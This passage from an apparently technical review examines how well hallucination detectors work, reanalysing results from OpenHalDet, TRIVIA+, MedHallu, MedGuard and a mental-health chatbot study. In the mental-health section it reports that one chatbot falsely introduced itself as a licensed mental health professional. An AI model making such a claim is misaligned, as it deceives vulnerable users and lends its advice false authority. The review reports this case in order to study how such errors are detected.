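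Probes can also detect hallucinations in parts of a long answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for a simple linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.93 for one trained together with a small add-on to the model. Semantic entropy scored 0.68 on the same test. At a false positive rate of 10%, the two probes had recalls of 0.70 and 0.78.

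A probe can only find errors that leave a recognisable trace in the model's hidden state. It can't detect that a fee changed after the model's training, and it may fail on subjects unlike its training examples. It also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model only through a vendor's interface usually can't use one.

### OpenHalDet

Detectors from different papers are hard to compare because they were tested on different models and questions. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on the same answers. The answers came from four open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 17 datasets covering question answering, retrieval-based answers, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool calls and multilingual reading. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it correct, a hallucination or an abstention. Li and colleagues left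 out the abstentions.

The detectors fall into three groups according to the access they need. Black-box detectors use only text, gray-box detectors also use token probabilities, and white-box detectors use internal states. The table gives the average AUROC for each group and the individual AUROC for the three best detectors, all on answers by Qwen3-8B. MIND is another probe on hidden states.

| Task | Black-box average | Gray-box average | White-box average | SAPLMA | MIND | Self-evaluation |
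|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Retrieval-based answers | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Summaries | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Science | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Code | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Tool calls | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
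| Multilingual reading | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| All datasets | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Thirteen of the 17 detectors (counting two versions of SelfCheckGPT separately) averaged between 0.58 and 0.65 on this model, not far above guessing. Semantic entropy was among the weakest, at 0.59. More access to the model's internals didn't guarantee a better score, since the white-box group contains the two best detectors but also one that averaged only 0.59.

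Even the best detectors did poorly on some tasks. SAPLMA did very well on tool calls but poorly on code. Self-evaluation was close to guessing on retrieval-based answers and multilingual reading. No detector reached 0.70 on summaries for any of the four models. MIND was the most consistent, averaging 0.74 to 0.76 on every model, while the original form of a probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B but 0.62 on Qwen3-8B. Results were similar with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on which MIND averaged 0.80 and semantic entropy 0.62 across seven datasets.

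OpenHalDet also offers evidence on consistent false beliefs. It includes TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.55 |
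| SAPLMA | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The two datasets differ in other ways, and the TruthfulQA figures are imprecise because the test is small. Still, detectors that rely on the model's uncertainty did much worse where the model was likely to give wrong answers with high confidence. SAPLMA did better there, perhaps because it had trained on other TruthfulQA answers and could learn which kinds of question lead to misconceptions. All the trained probes in OpenHalDet had this advantage, since Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. The probes are likely to score lower for an operator whose traffic differs from the training data.

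Several details of the method make small differences in these scores unreliable. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label even the code, which they could have run, so some of the low code scores may come from wrong labels. They also reverse a detector's scores whenever its AUROC would fall below 0.5. Under this rule, pure guessing would average about 0.59 on a code test with 33 answers, a third of them bad. For Qwen3-8B, every score on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA is a multiple of 1/128, which implies that the test had only 64 pairs of good and bad answers. As few as 16 answers could produce that many pairs.

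Semantic entropy may also do better than its scores here suggest. Li and colleagues weight each sample by its likelihood, which can vary widely between long answers. If the log-likelihoods of two samples differ by 10, the likelier one gets about 22,000 times the weight, and the entropy is close to zero regardless of what the samples mean. This could explain why, for Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.71 on short trivia answers but 0.51 on mathematics, where answers include written-out reasoning.

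### TRIVIA+

TRIVIA+ is a human-labelled test with much longer sources than earlier tests of its kind. It pairs each of 3,224 answers from three models with a question and a source text. The sources average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Eighteen trained annotators judged the answers sentence by sentence, and up to six people labelled the same sentence when they disagreed. An answer counts as unfaithful if it makes at least one factual claim that the source contradicts or doesn't mention, and 35% of the answers did.

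The task was hard even for people. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, sources under 1,000 characters | F1, sources over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Same judge with three examples | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
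| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Judge with an automatically improved prompt | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B fine-tuned on labelled answers | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.52 at this prevalence. The highest achievable score is uncertain, but if 11% of the final labels were wrong, with errors spread evenly, a perfect detector would score about 0.85. The best observed F1, 0.69, is about halfway between the two.

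The plain judge leads because of its results on long sources. On short ones, SelfCheckGPT with Claude and the fine-tuned model both beat it, but their F1 fell by more than 0.2 on sources over 5,000 characters, while the judge's fell by 0.09. The fine-tuned model had little chance to learn from long sources, because Chen and colleagues dropped the longest 16% of its training examples. On RAGTruth, an older test with shorter sources, that model beat the judge by 0.67 to 0.62. The comparison on TRIVIA+ slightly favours the other two detectors, because Chen and colleagues chose those detectors' thresholds to maximise F1 on the test answers themselves, while the judge just gave a yes or a no.

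Chen and colleagues then replaced the human test labels with four sets of noisy ones. For three sets they made 15% of the labels wrong, either by flipping labels at random or by using the votes of annotators who disagreed with the majority. Random flips lowered the plain judge's F1 from 0.69 to 0.61. Dissenting votes lowered it less, to 0.65 or 0.68 depending on how the researchers picked them.

A language model wrote the fourth set of labels. These matched the human labels 74.9% of the time, exactly the plain judge's accuracy, so they are probably that judge's own verdicts. Against these labels, the judge with three examples scored 0.93 instead of 0.69. The gain came from repeating the labelling model's mistakes, so a high score for an LLM judge means little if a similar judge wrote the labels.

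Noise in the training labels mattered less, lowering the fine-tuned model's F1 from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64. Random label flips lowered F1 as much as any other kind of error in this test, although the paper's introduction says that errors tied to particular answers hinder detection significantly, unlike random ones.

### Newer models and search

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and most of the models in OpenHalDet are small. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested a much newer judge, gpt-6-sol, on 9,852 items. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad answers it flagged and the share of good answers it passed, ranged from 77% for answers that contradict themselves to 83% for answers that depart from a source. They gave it no search tool and asked for a verdict without an explanation, so a different set-up might do better.

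On source-based answers from RAGTruth, gpt-6-sol and the cheap decision model pplx had the same balanced accuracy but different error rates. gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 28.8% of good answers, while pplx missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. In a product where 2% of answers are bad, about 6% of gpt-6-sol's flags would be correct, compared with 30% of pplx's. An operator who blocks flagged answers would probably prefer pplx, while one who sends them to a second check might prefer gpt-6-sol.

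Raising the threshold would not easily fix gpt-6-sol's false alarms, because its confidence was at least 90% in 69% of its mistakes. Combining cheap models worked better. When pplx passed its least confident cases to a second decision model, balanced accuracy on source-based answers rose from 82.7% to 84.6%, at a few percent of gpt-6-sol's cost. But a strong judge can also raise few false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of 20 real hallucinations in scientific peer reviews with a false positive rate of 0.3%.

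Checking facts about the world is harder when the judge has no source. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the individual claims in long answers. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of the unsupported claims on the VeriFastScore test and 42% on FaStFact-Bench. Zheng and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, EAVer, to group related claims, search the web when it is unsure and reuse what it finds.

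| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted (VeriFastScore / FaStFact-Bench) | Macro F1 (VeriFastScore / FaStFact-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 69% / 42% | 0.65 / 0.72 |
| SAFE, a 2024 search pipeline | 107 | 64% / 66% | 0.63 / 0.62 |
| VeriFastScore, a 2025 search pipeline | 16 | 38% / 36% | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| EAVer | 3 | 42% / 36% | 0.73 / 0.74 |

Searching more often did not make a checker more accurate. SAFE ran a separate search for almost every claim and still had a lower macro F1 than Claude Opus 4.8 without search. EAVer had the highest macro F1 on both tests, but it was trained on data from VeriFastScore. On FaStFact-Bench, which has human labels and wasn't used in its training, EAVer led Claude Opus 4.8 by less than 0.02. Zheng and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.8 with a search tool, and with one it might well beat EAVer.

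## Detection of medical and mental-health errors

Detectors judge medical answers better when they have a source to check against. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 language models detect false medical answers. The best, GPT-4o, had an F1 of 0.74 when it saw only the question and the answer, and 0.88 when it also saw text from the research paper behind the question. On answers the researchers classed as hard, its F1 without that text was 0.625.

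### How MedHallu produces false answers

Pandit and colleagues built a test from 10,000 questions in PubMedQA, a collection based on the abstracts of biomedical papers. Experts had annotated 1,000 of the questions, and the other 9,000 had machine-made labels. For each question, the language model Qwen2.5-14B read the correct answer and the supporting text, then wrote a false answer of about the same length. Each false answer was based on one of four errors: misreading the question, leaving out essential information, giving the wrong biological mechanism or inventing evidence. Misread questions accounted for 76% of the false answers and invented evidence for 0.5%, so the test contains very little of the outright fabrication that people often associate with hallucination.

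Three smaller models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) then compared each false answer with the true one, without the supporting text, and picked the one that seemed more accurate. A false answer counted as easy if it fooled one model, medium if it fooled two, and hard if it fooled all three. An entailment model then rejected false answers that meant the same as the correct one. If an answer fooled none of the three models or failed the entailment check, the generator tried again with feedback on the failed attempt. After repeated failures, the researchers kept the attempt most similar to the correct answer and counted it as easy.

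In the detection test itself, a model sees one answer at a time and replies 1 for hallucinated or 0 for factual.

### Recall and false alarms

Pandit and colleagues report F1 and precision but not recall, which follows from the other two:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F1 \times \text{precision}}{2 \times \text{precision} - F1}$$

For GPT-4o without the source text, this is 0.737 × 0.723 / (1.446 − 0.737), or about 0.75.

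The paper doesn't state what share of the answers were false. Each question comes with one true and one false answer, which suggests an even split. The weakest models also had a precision close to 0.5, which is what random flagging would produce if half the answers were false. Assuming an even split, the false positive rate can be calculated from the published figures.

| Model | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | F1 with source | Recall with source | False positive rate with source |
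|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Gemma-2-9B missed about 60% of the false answers without the source and 13% with it, but it also raised more false alarms when it had the source. GPT-4o improved on both measures.

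The small Qwen2.5-3B had a higher F1 than several larger models, and Pandit and colleagues conclude from this that a model's size is not necessarily linked to its ability to detect errors. But Qwen2.5-3B's F1 was high only because it flagged most answers, including about 80% of the true ones and 78% of the false ones, so it couldn't tell them apart. When half the answers are false, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.67, and GPT-4o was the only one of the 14 models to beat that without the source.

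Medical training didn't help much either. Without the source, the four medically trained models averaged 0.52 and the nine general models other than GPT-4o averaged 0.55. With the source, the medical models averaged 0.66 and the general models 0.79. The score of one medical model, OpenBioLLM, fell from 0.48 to 0.42 when it was given the source.

The researchers also let the models answer "not sure". Without the source, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.80, but it judged only 34% of the answers. Qwen2.5-14B's F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.76, but it judged only 28%. These scores must exclude the undecided answers, because Qwen2.5-14B's figures imply a recall of about 0.7, which a model that judged so few answers could not reach over the whole test. An operator who used this option would still have to decide what to do with the roughly two-thirds of answers left unjudged. When given the source, GPT-4o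 judged 95% of the answers.

### What the 0.625 means

Without the source, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.84 on easy answers, 0.76 on medium ones and 0.625 on hard ones. If each hard false answer is paired with its true counterpart, a detector that flagged everything would have a higher F1 on the hard items than the best model. GPT-4o still flagged hard false answers about twice as often as true ones, catching about 59% of them, assuming that it flags 29% of true answers in every group. With the source, its F1 on hard items was 0.81.

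The hard items were chosen because three of the tested models got them wrong, so those models' low F1 scores on these items (0.45, 0.35 and 0.40) are to be expected. GPT-4o was not used in the selection, but it comes from the same developer as GPT-4o mini, one of the three, and may share some of its weaknesses.

If the three models had guessed at random and independently, only about one in seven of the answers that fooled at least one of them would have fooled all three. In MedHallu, more than a third of the false answers are hard, meaning they fooled all three, so the models tended to make the same mistakes. Some of these answers probably contain real errors that are difficult to spot. Others may be labeled false because of one study's finding that a well-informed reader wouldn't guess.

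One hard item asks whether visual loss from amblyopia (lazy eye) is permanent. The dataset's correct answer is that older people who lose sight in their good eye can recover some vision in the weaker one. Its "hallucinated" answer is that the loss is permanent unless treated in childhood, which is close to the traditional medical view, so a detector with only general knowledge could reasonably accept it. Selecting the answers that fool every model will tend to include items like this, as well as any with wrong labels.

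The highest score observed, 0.625, comes from models from 2024 and early 2025 that had no source, tested on items chosen because similar models failed them. It is a poor guide to the highest score attainable, which is at least 0.81 on the same items for a detector with the source. The score could also rise simply because newer models no longer make the mistakes that GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B made.

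### Newer models on MedHallu

*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of guard models for medical text and compares them with leading general models. One comparison uses pairs of true and false answers from MedHallu. The stricter of its two measures counts a pair as correct only if the detector passes the true answer and flags the false one. Random guessing would score 25% on this measure.

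| Model | Both answers right | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 0.86 |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 0.75 |
| MedGuard hallucination specialist (27B) | 54% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 | 50% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38% | 0.65 |

GPT-4o's results from 2025 correspond to a macro F1 of about 0.73 without the source and 0.88 with it. Li, Tian and colleagues don't make clear whether the newer models were given the source. If the models didn't have it, Claude Fable 5 is far better than GPT-4o was, while GPT-5.6 is no better. If they had it, none of them improved on GPT-4o. The 27-billion-parameter specialist did no better than average here, even though its training data included material from PubMedQA, the collection from which MedHallu was built.

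In a second experiment, the models could search a fixed collection of medical literature before judging 706 MedHallu answers, half of them false. The experiment did not include Claude, Gemini or GPT-5.6. In the table below, the recall and false positive rates for GLM-5.2, a large general model, and the MedGuard specialist are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

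| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGuard search specialist (27B) | 76% | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Baichuan-M2 (medical) | 52% | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Flagging everything | 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The MedGuard specialist catches about half of the false answers and wrongly flags about one true answer in 50. That would make it a far more useful filter in practice than flagging everything, although its F1 score is barely higher. If 2% of a product's answers were false, roughly a third of the specialist's flags would be correct, compared with about 2% of Baichuan-M2's.

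Baichuan-M2 flagged 557 of the 706 answers without searching at all. The small model Qwen3.5-4B searched in only 6% of cases. It rejected a true answer about nerve cells because no supporting evidence "was retrieved to verify this claim", but it had not searched for any. The version of the same model that Li, Tian and colleagues trained to search found the original study and accepted the answer. All their trained versions searched in every case.

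A detector that searches for evidence can still make errors if it stops too soon or misreads what it finds. One question was whether doctors can predict the course of polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease, when it begins. A broad search returned a statement that they can't predict it for individual patients, and the untrained detector rejected a true answer about specific risk factors. The trained detector searched again and found a study of 176 patients that supported the answer. In another case, both detectors found the same abstract on a cancer drug. According to the abstract, the drug alone slowed tumour growth and only a combination stopped it, but the untrained detector accepted the claim that the drug alone was enough.

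### Drug interactions and contraindications

Li, Tian and colleagues also built a benchmark of 7,294 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response to the same medical case. Its tasks include clinical advice, drug safety, professional rules and ethics. The table shows four of its 11 parts and the average across all 11.

| Model | Clinical advice | Medical ethics-based safety | Drug interactions | Contraindications | Average of all 11 |
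|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| MedGuard 27B | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

MedGuard has the highest average, but its developers also made the benchmark, and their training data included examples built for the two drug tasks. In their separate comparison on five hallucination sets, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.91 and the MedGuard specialist scored 0.89. General-purpose guard models did much worse on the benchmark's text tasks, averaging between 0.54 and 0.65.

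In the drug-interaction task, the detector reads a consultation and a proposed drug and must judge whether the drug is safe with what the patient already takes. In the contraindication task, it must judge whether the drug suits the patient's condition. The two examples in each pair share the same consultation and differ only in the drug, so the detector needs pharmacological knowledge to tell them apart and can't rely on an alarming tone or an unusual patient.

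No model scored above 0.61 on drug interactions or 0.67 on contraindications. The researchers label these scores F1, but they are probably macro F1, because the commercial models' results on other tasks match the macro F1 reported elsewhere. In that case, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were at chance on interactions, since guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.50 on balanced pairs. If the drug scores are the F1 for unsafe responses alone, no model did better than flagging every response, which would score 0.67.

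Wrong labels can't explain much of this. Licensed physicians reviewed 500 examples from the medical-safety part of the benchmark and agreed with 98.6% of the labels. Interactions make up about 27% of that part, so even if all the wrong labels were on interactions, only about 5% of the interaction labels would be wrong.

Li, Tian and colleagues built 16,000 training examples on drug interactions, but they improved detection only slightly. The MedGuard model trained with them scored 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the Qwen model it started from. Each interaction is a separate fact about a pair of drugs, and learning some of them doesn't teach a model the rest. Looking up the two drugs in a database would probably work better than using a larger model.

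### Finding the error in the text

Li, Tian and colleagues tested detectors on 597 clinical notes from MEDEC, a dataset in which some notes have one wrong sentence. They measured how often the detectors correctly judged whether a note contained an error. Because a doctor warned of an error still has to find it, they also measured how often the detectors were right when they had to identify the wrong sentence as well.

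| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and right sentence |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (medical, 8B) | 55% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59% | 53% |
| MedGuard localization specialist (27B) | 78% | 77% |

In 13% of all the notes, HuatuoGPT-o1 correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong sentence. These three untrained models had F1 scores close to 0.70 but accuracy below 60%, because they flagged most of the notes, including the correct ones. A detector that flags nearly everything will often be right that a note contains an error without having found the error.

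The MedGuard specialist almost always located the errors it detected. Some of this success could come from how such datasets are made. The researchers audited 1,339 training examples with errors and found that 82% of the errors were in the last third of the text, so a model could do fairly well by flagging sentences near the end. They added examples with errors in other positions to make this shortcut less effective. However, a version trained only on the original examples did nearly as well on MEDEC (76% versus 77%), so this test can't show whether the extra examples worked.

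A correct verdict can also have a poor justification. In the tests with a search tool, Li, Tian and colleagues had three language models check whether each verdict followed from the evidence the detector had retrieved. The untrained Qwen3.5-27B had consistent and sufficient support for 30% to 49% of its verdicts, and the trained version for 64% to 75%, depending on which model did the checking.

### Mental-health chatbots

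Replies in a mental-health chat often contain few claims that a detector can look up. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,418 chatbot replies, and 87 of them (1.97%) contained a hallucination. The chatbots made these errors on their own, unlike the false answers in MedHallu. Three people from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and caregivers, judged each reply, and a senior expert settled any disagreement.

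Some of the errors were false claims about the chatbot itself. Asked about a treatment for depression, one chatbot introduced itself as "a licensed mental health professional". An LLM judge gave this reply a hallucination score of 2 out of 10 and called it mostly accurate. The medical content may well have been accurate, but a patient could give the advice more weight because of the false credential.

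| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| o3 as judge | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| SAC3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier on simple text statistics | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Classifier on features scored by a language model | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

All three judges missed at least 85% of the hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 55%, close to chance, because it passed nearly every reply. Every reply it flagged did contain a hallucination. SAC3, which checks whether answers stay consistent across reworded questions and different models, detected none of the hallucinations but still had an accuracy of 90%.

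To do better, Hussain and colleagues split the judgment into smaller questions. A language model rates each reply on features such as contradictions, invented names, factual accuracy, hedging and professional tone. A conventional classifier then learns from human labels how to combine these ratings with the judge's own scores. The researchers argue that a model can rate hedging on a scale of 1 to 10 more reliably than it can decide what counts as a hallucination in therapy.

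The results offer only modest support for this. A classifier that used 29 simple statistics, such as a reply's length and punctuation, reached an F1 of 0.66. Hussain and colleagues also point out that their rating for invented names, used alone, had a higher F1 than the judge's hallucination score (0.58 versus 0.48). But its AUROC was only 0.52, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.64 for the judge's score. The higher F1 probably came from flagging more replies.

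The classifier's F1 of 0.72 also doesn't apply to the mix of replies that the researchers collected, of which 1.97% were hallucinations. They describe it as a result under "realistic imbalance", but at that rate, a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.67 would give an accuracy of about 99%. The reported accuracy was 75%, which roughly fits a balanced sample, where flagging every reply would give an F1 of 0.67.

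The precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 20% of the good replies. Applied to all 4,418 replies, it would catch about 59 of the 87 hallucinations and flag nearly 900 good replies. About 6% of its flags would be correct, and its F1 would be 0.11. The same problem affects the other rows in the table, where GPT-4o-mini's figures fit a balanced sample and those for GPT-5 and o3 fit one with about 4% hallucinations, so their precision and F1 scores aren't comparable. Recall doesn't depend on the share of hallucinations in the sample, and by that measure the judges clearly did worse than the classifier.

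The scores are also imprecise because the data contain so few hallucinations. For one of the best versions of the classifier, F1 had a standard deviation of 0.13 across five splits. On a public set of 994 conversations with many more hallucinations, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.85, while GPT-4o-mini's recall fell to 0.02.

### Whether human disagreement limits the score

Hussain and colleagues compared their classifier with individual human annotators and report an average F1 of 0.54 for the annotators. That average includes only the 55 of 233 annotators whose F1 was at least 0.2. Some of the excluded annotators had scored zero only because none of the replies they saw contained an error.

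| Group | Annotators | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 15 | 0.67 |
| Patients | 17 | 0.62 |
| Care partners | 4 | 0.56 |
| Licensed providers | 9 | 0.43 |
| Researchers | 9 | 0.41 |

The 0.54 is the average of the five group scores, which gives four care partners as much weight as 17 patients. Weighting by the number of people gives 0.56. Removing the low scorers raised the average, but the comparison may still be unfair to the humans. If annotators saw no errors in their batches, those batches probably had the natural mix of replies rather than a balanced one. A person with the classifier's recall could wrongly flag only about 1.7% of good replies and still reach an F1 of 0.54 at an error prevalence of 1.97%, whereas the classifier wrongly flagged about 20%.

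A detector can score higher than the annotators' average. Richie and colleagues argued, in discussing agreement rates, that combining several people's judgments can produce better labels than any one person's. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The limit on a detector's score depends on the errors left in the labels after the panel and the senior expert have finished.

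Those errors could still matter a great deal. As in the earlier calculation, if 2% of labels were wrong and hallucinations had a prevalence of 2%, half of the hallucination labels would be wrong. Building a balanced test set afterwards wouldn't fix this, because the sample would include the mislabeled examples. A perfect detector would flag only half of the examples labeled as hallucinations and score about 0.67. Such mistakes were probably rarer than in this example, because three people had to agree.

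The licensed providers did worse than the general public, which is more worrying. Hussain and colleagues suggest that experience of mental illness gives patients and caregivers a useful perspective, but that wouldn't explain why the public scored highest. The groups are small, so the result could be chance, but the final labels may also reflect a lay view of a good reply more than a clinical one. In that case, a detector could raise its score by disagreeing with clinicians.

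### Omissions

A reply can be dangerous without containing anything false. Hussain and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions thoughts of self-harm and asks what to do. The chatbot suggests reaching out to a friend or family member but doesn't mention a crisis line, emergency services or professional help. An entailment check would miss the omission because it examines only the claims a reply makes. Omissions are also hard for a streaming filter to detect, because the missing advice could still come in the next sentence.

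Incomplete answers were the hardest category in MedHallu to detect. Qwen2.5-7B identified 54% of them, compared with 77% of answers with invented evidence. The prompt may partly explain the gap. Pandit and colleagues define incomplete answers in their paper as ones that omit essential details, but they prompted the detector to look for answers that say what is untrue without giving the correct information. A detector that followed the prompt exactly would pass an answer that only left out details.

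The mental-health study also used a separate set of 3,368 replies, 124 of which had an omission. LLM judges that had missed most hallucinations flagged far too many of these replies as incomplete. o3 caught 86% of the omissions, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about three-quarters of the complete replies. GPT-5 caught 72% and flagged about half of the complete ones. A reply could nearly always have included more, so a judge needs criteria for which omissions are serious.

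The classifier's F1 for omissions was 0.64, below the 0.67 it would get by flagging everything in a balanced sample. At the natural rate of omissions, about 7% of its flags would be correct. Hussain and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge and got a better F1, 0.70, on a balanced set of 248 replies after adding two worked examples to its prompt. For hallucinations, eight examples raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.23 to 0.52 on a set of 486 replies, a larger gain but still a low score.

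A written rule could make the task more definite. If a rule requires every reply to a mention of self-harm to include a crisis line, the detector only has to check for the crisis line. Li, Tian and colleagues tested the effect of supplying such rules for medical risks in general. The average macro F1 of a 9-billion-parameter model trained to apply rules rose from 0.87 to 0.90 when given the relevant rule, while the score of the model without that training fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.78. Their specialist localization model was also trained to identify where a missing warning belongs, for example between the third and fourth sentences, so that the chatbot can add it without rewriting the whole reply.

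## Detection in law, finance, science and code

A detector that does well on general text can do much worse on specialist text, but the subject alone doesn't predict the drop. In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used seven tests to measure how well language models check answers against their sources. GPT-4.1 did better on questions about Covid-19 than on HaluEval, a general test with false answers written by ChatGPT. It scored lowest on questions about company finances.

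### One detector on six tests

The table gives macro F1 on six of the tests. Qwen3-32B appears twice because it can either answer directly or reason in writing first.

| Test | Bad / good answers | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | Qwen3-32B, direct | Qwen3-32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 5,010 / 4,990 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| RAGTruth (source-based answers) | 160 / 740 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
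| FinanceBench (company finances) | 500 / 500 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 500 / 500 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| CovidQA | 500 / 500 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 500 / 500 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Much of the difficulty with finance seems to be arithmetic. FinanceBench involves a lot of calculation, and o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.89 on it, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4.1. Comparing a single model with and without reasoning is cleaner. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score by 0.17 on FinanceBench and slightly lowered it on HaluEval.

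GPT-4.1's low score on RAGTruth comes instead from missed hallucinations. Its published accuracy and average recall imply that it caught only about 33% of them and wrongly flagged 9% of the good answers. The shortage of bad answers in the test doesn't explain the score, because the same error rates on a balanced test would give an even lower macro F1 of 0.58. o4-mini caught about 77% of the hallucinations but wrongly flagged 20% of the good answers.

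### From general text to scientific claims

GPT-4.1 had no special training for any of these tests. A small classifier trained on one kind of text can fail completely on another. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 21,000 HaluEval examples. They then applied it to SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts that support or contradict them.

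| Training | Test | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa on HaluEval | HaluEval | 0.91 | 0.915 | 0.977 |
| DeBERTa on HaluEval | SciFact | 0.35 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa on SciFact | SciFact | 0.60 | 0.488 | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa on HaluEval, then SciFact | SciFact | 0.47 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT on SciFact | SciFact | 0.76 | 0.627 | 0.808 |

Detection falls from an AUROC of 0.977 on general text to 0.515 on scientific text, and from an F1 of 0.915 to 0.517. Comparing the F1 of 0.915 with the AUROC of 0.808 would mix two metrics and make the loss look much smaller than it was. Flagging all 106 test claims would give the same F1 as the untuned detector's 0.517 if 37 of the claims were bad, as the detector's accuracy suggests.

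PubMedBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical papers, recovered some of the loss. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it caught 21 of the 37 bad claims and wrongly flagged 9 of the 69 good ones. Chundru and Biswas conclude that the text used to pretrain a model matters more than the examples used to train it as a detector. Their evidence is thin, because they had only 484 SciFact examples for training, and DeBERTa had failed to learn even HaluEval from 2,100. The test is also so small that the AUROC of 0.808 has a margin of error of about 0.09.

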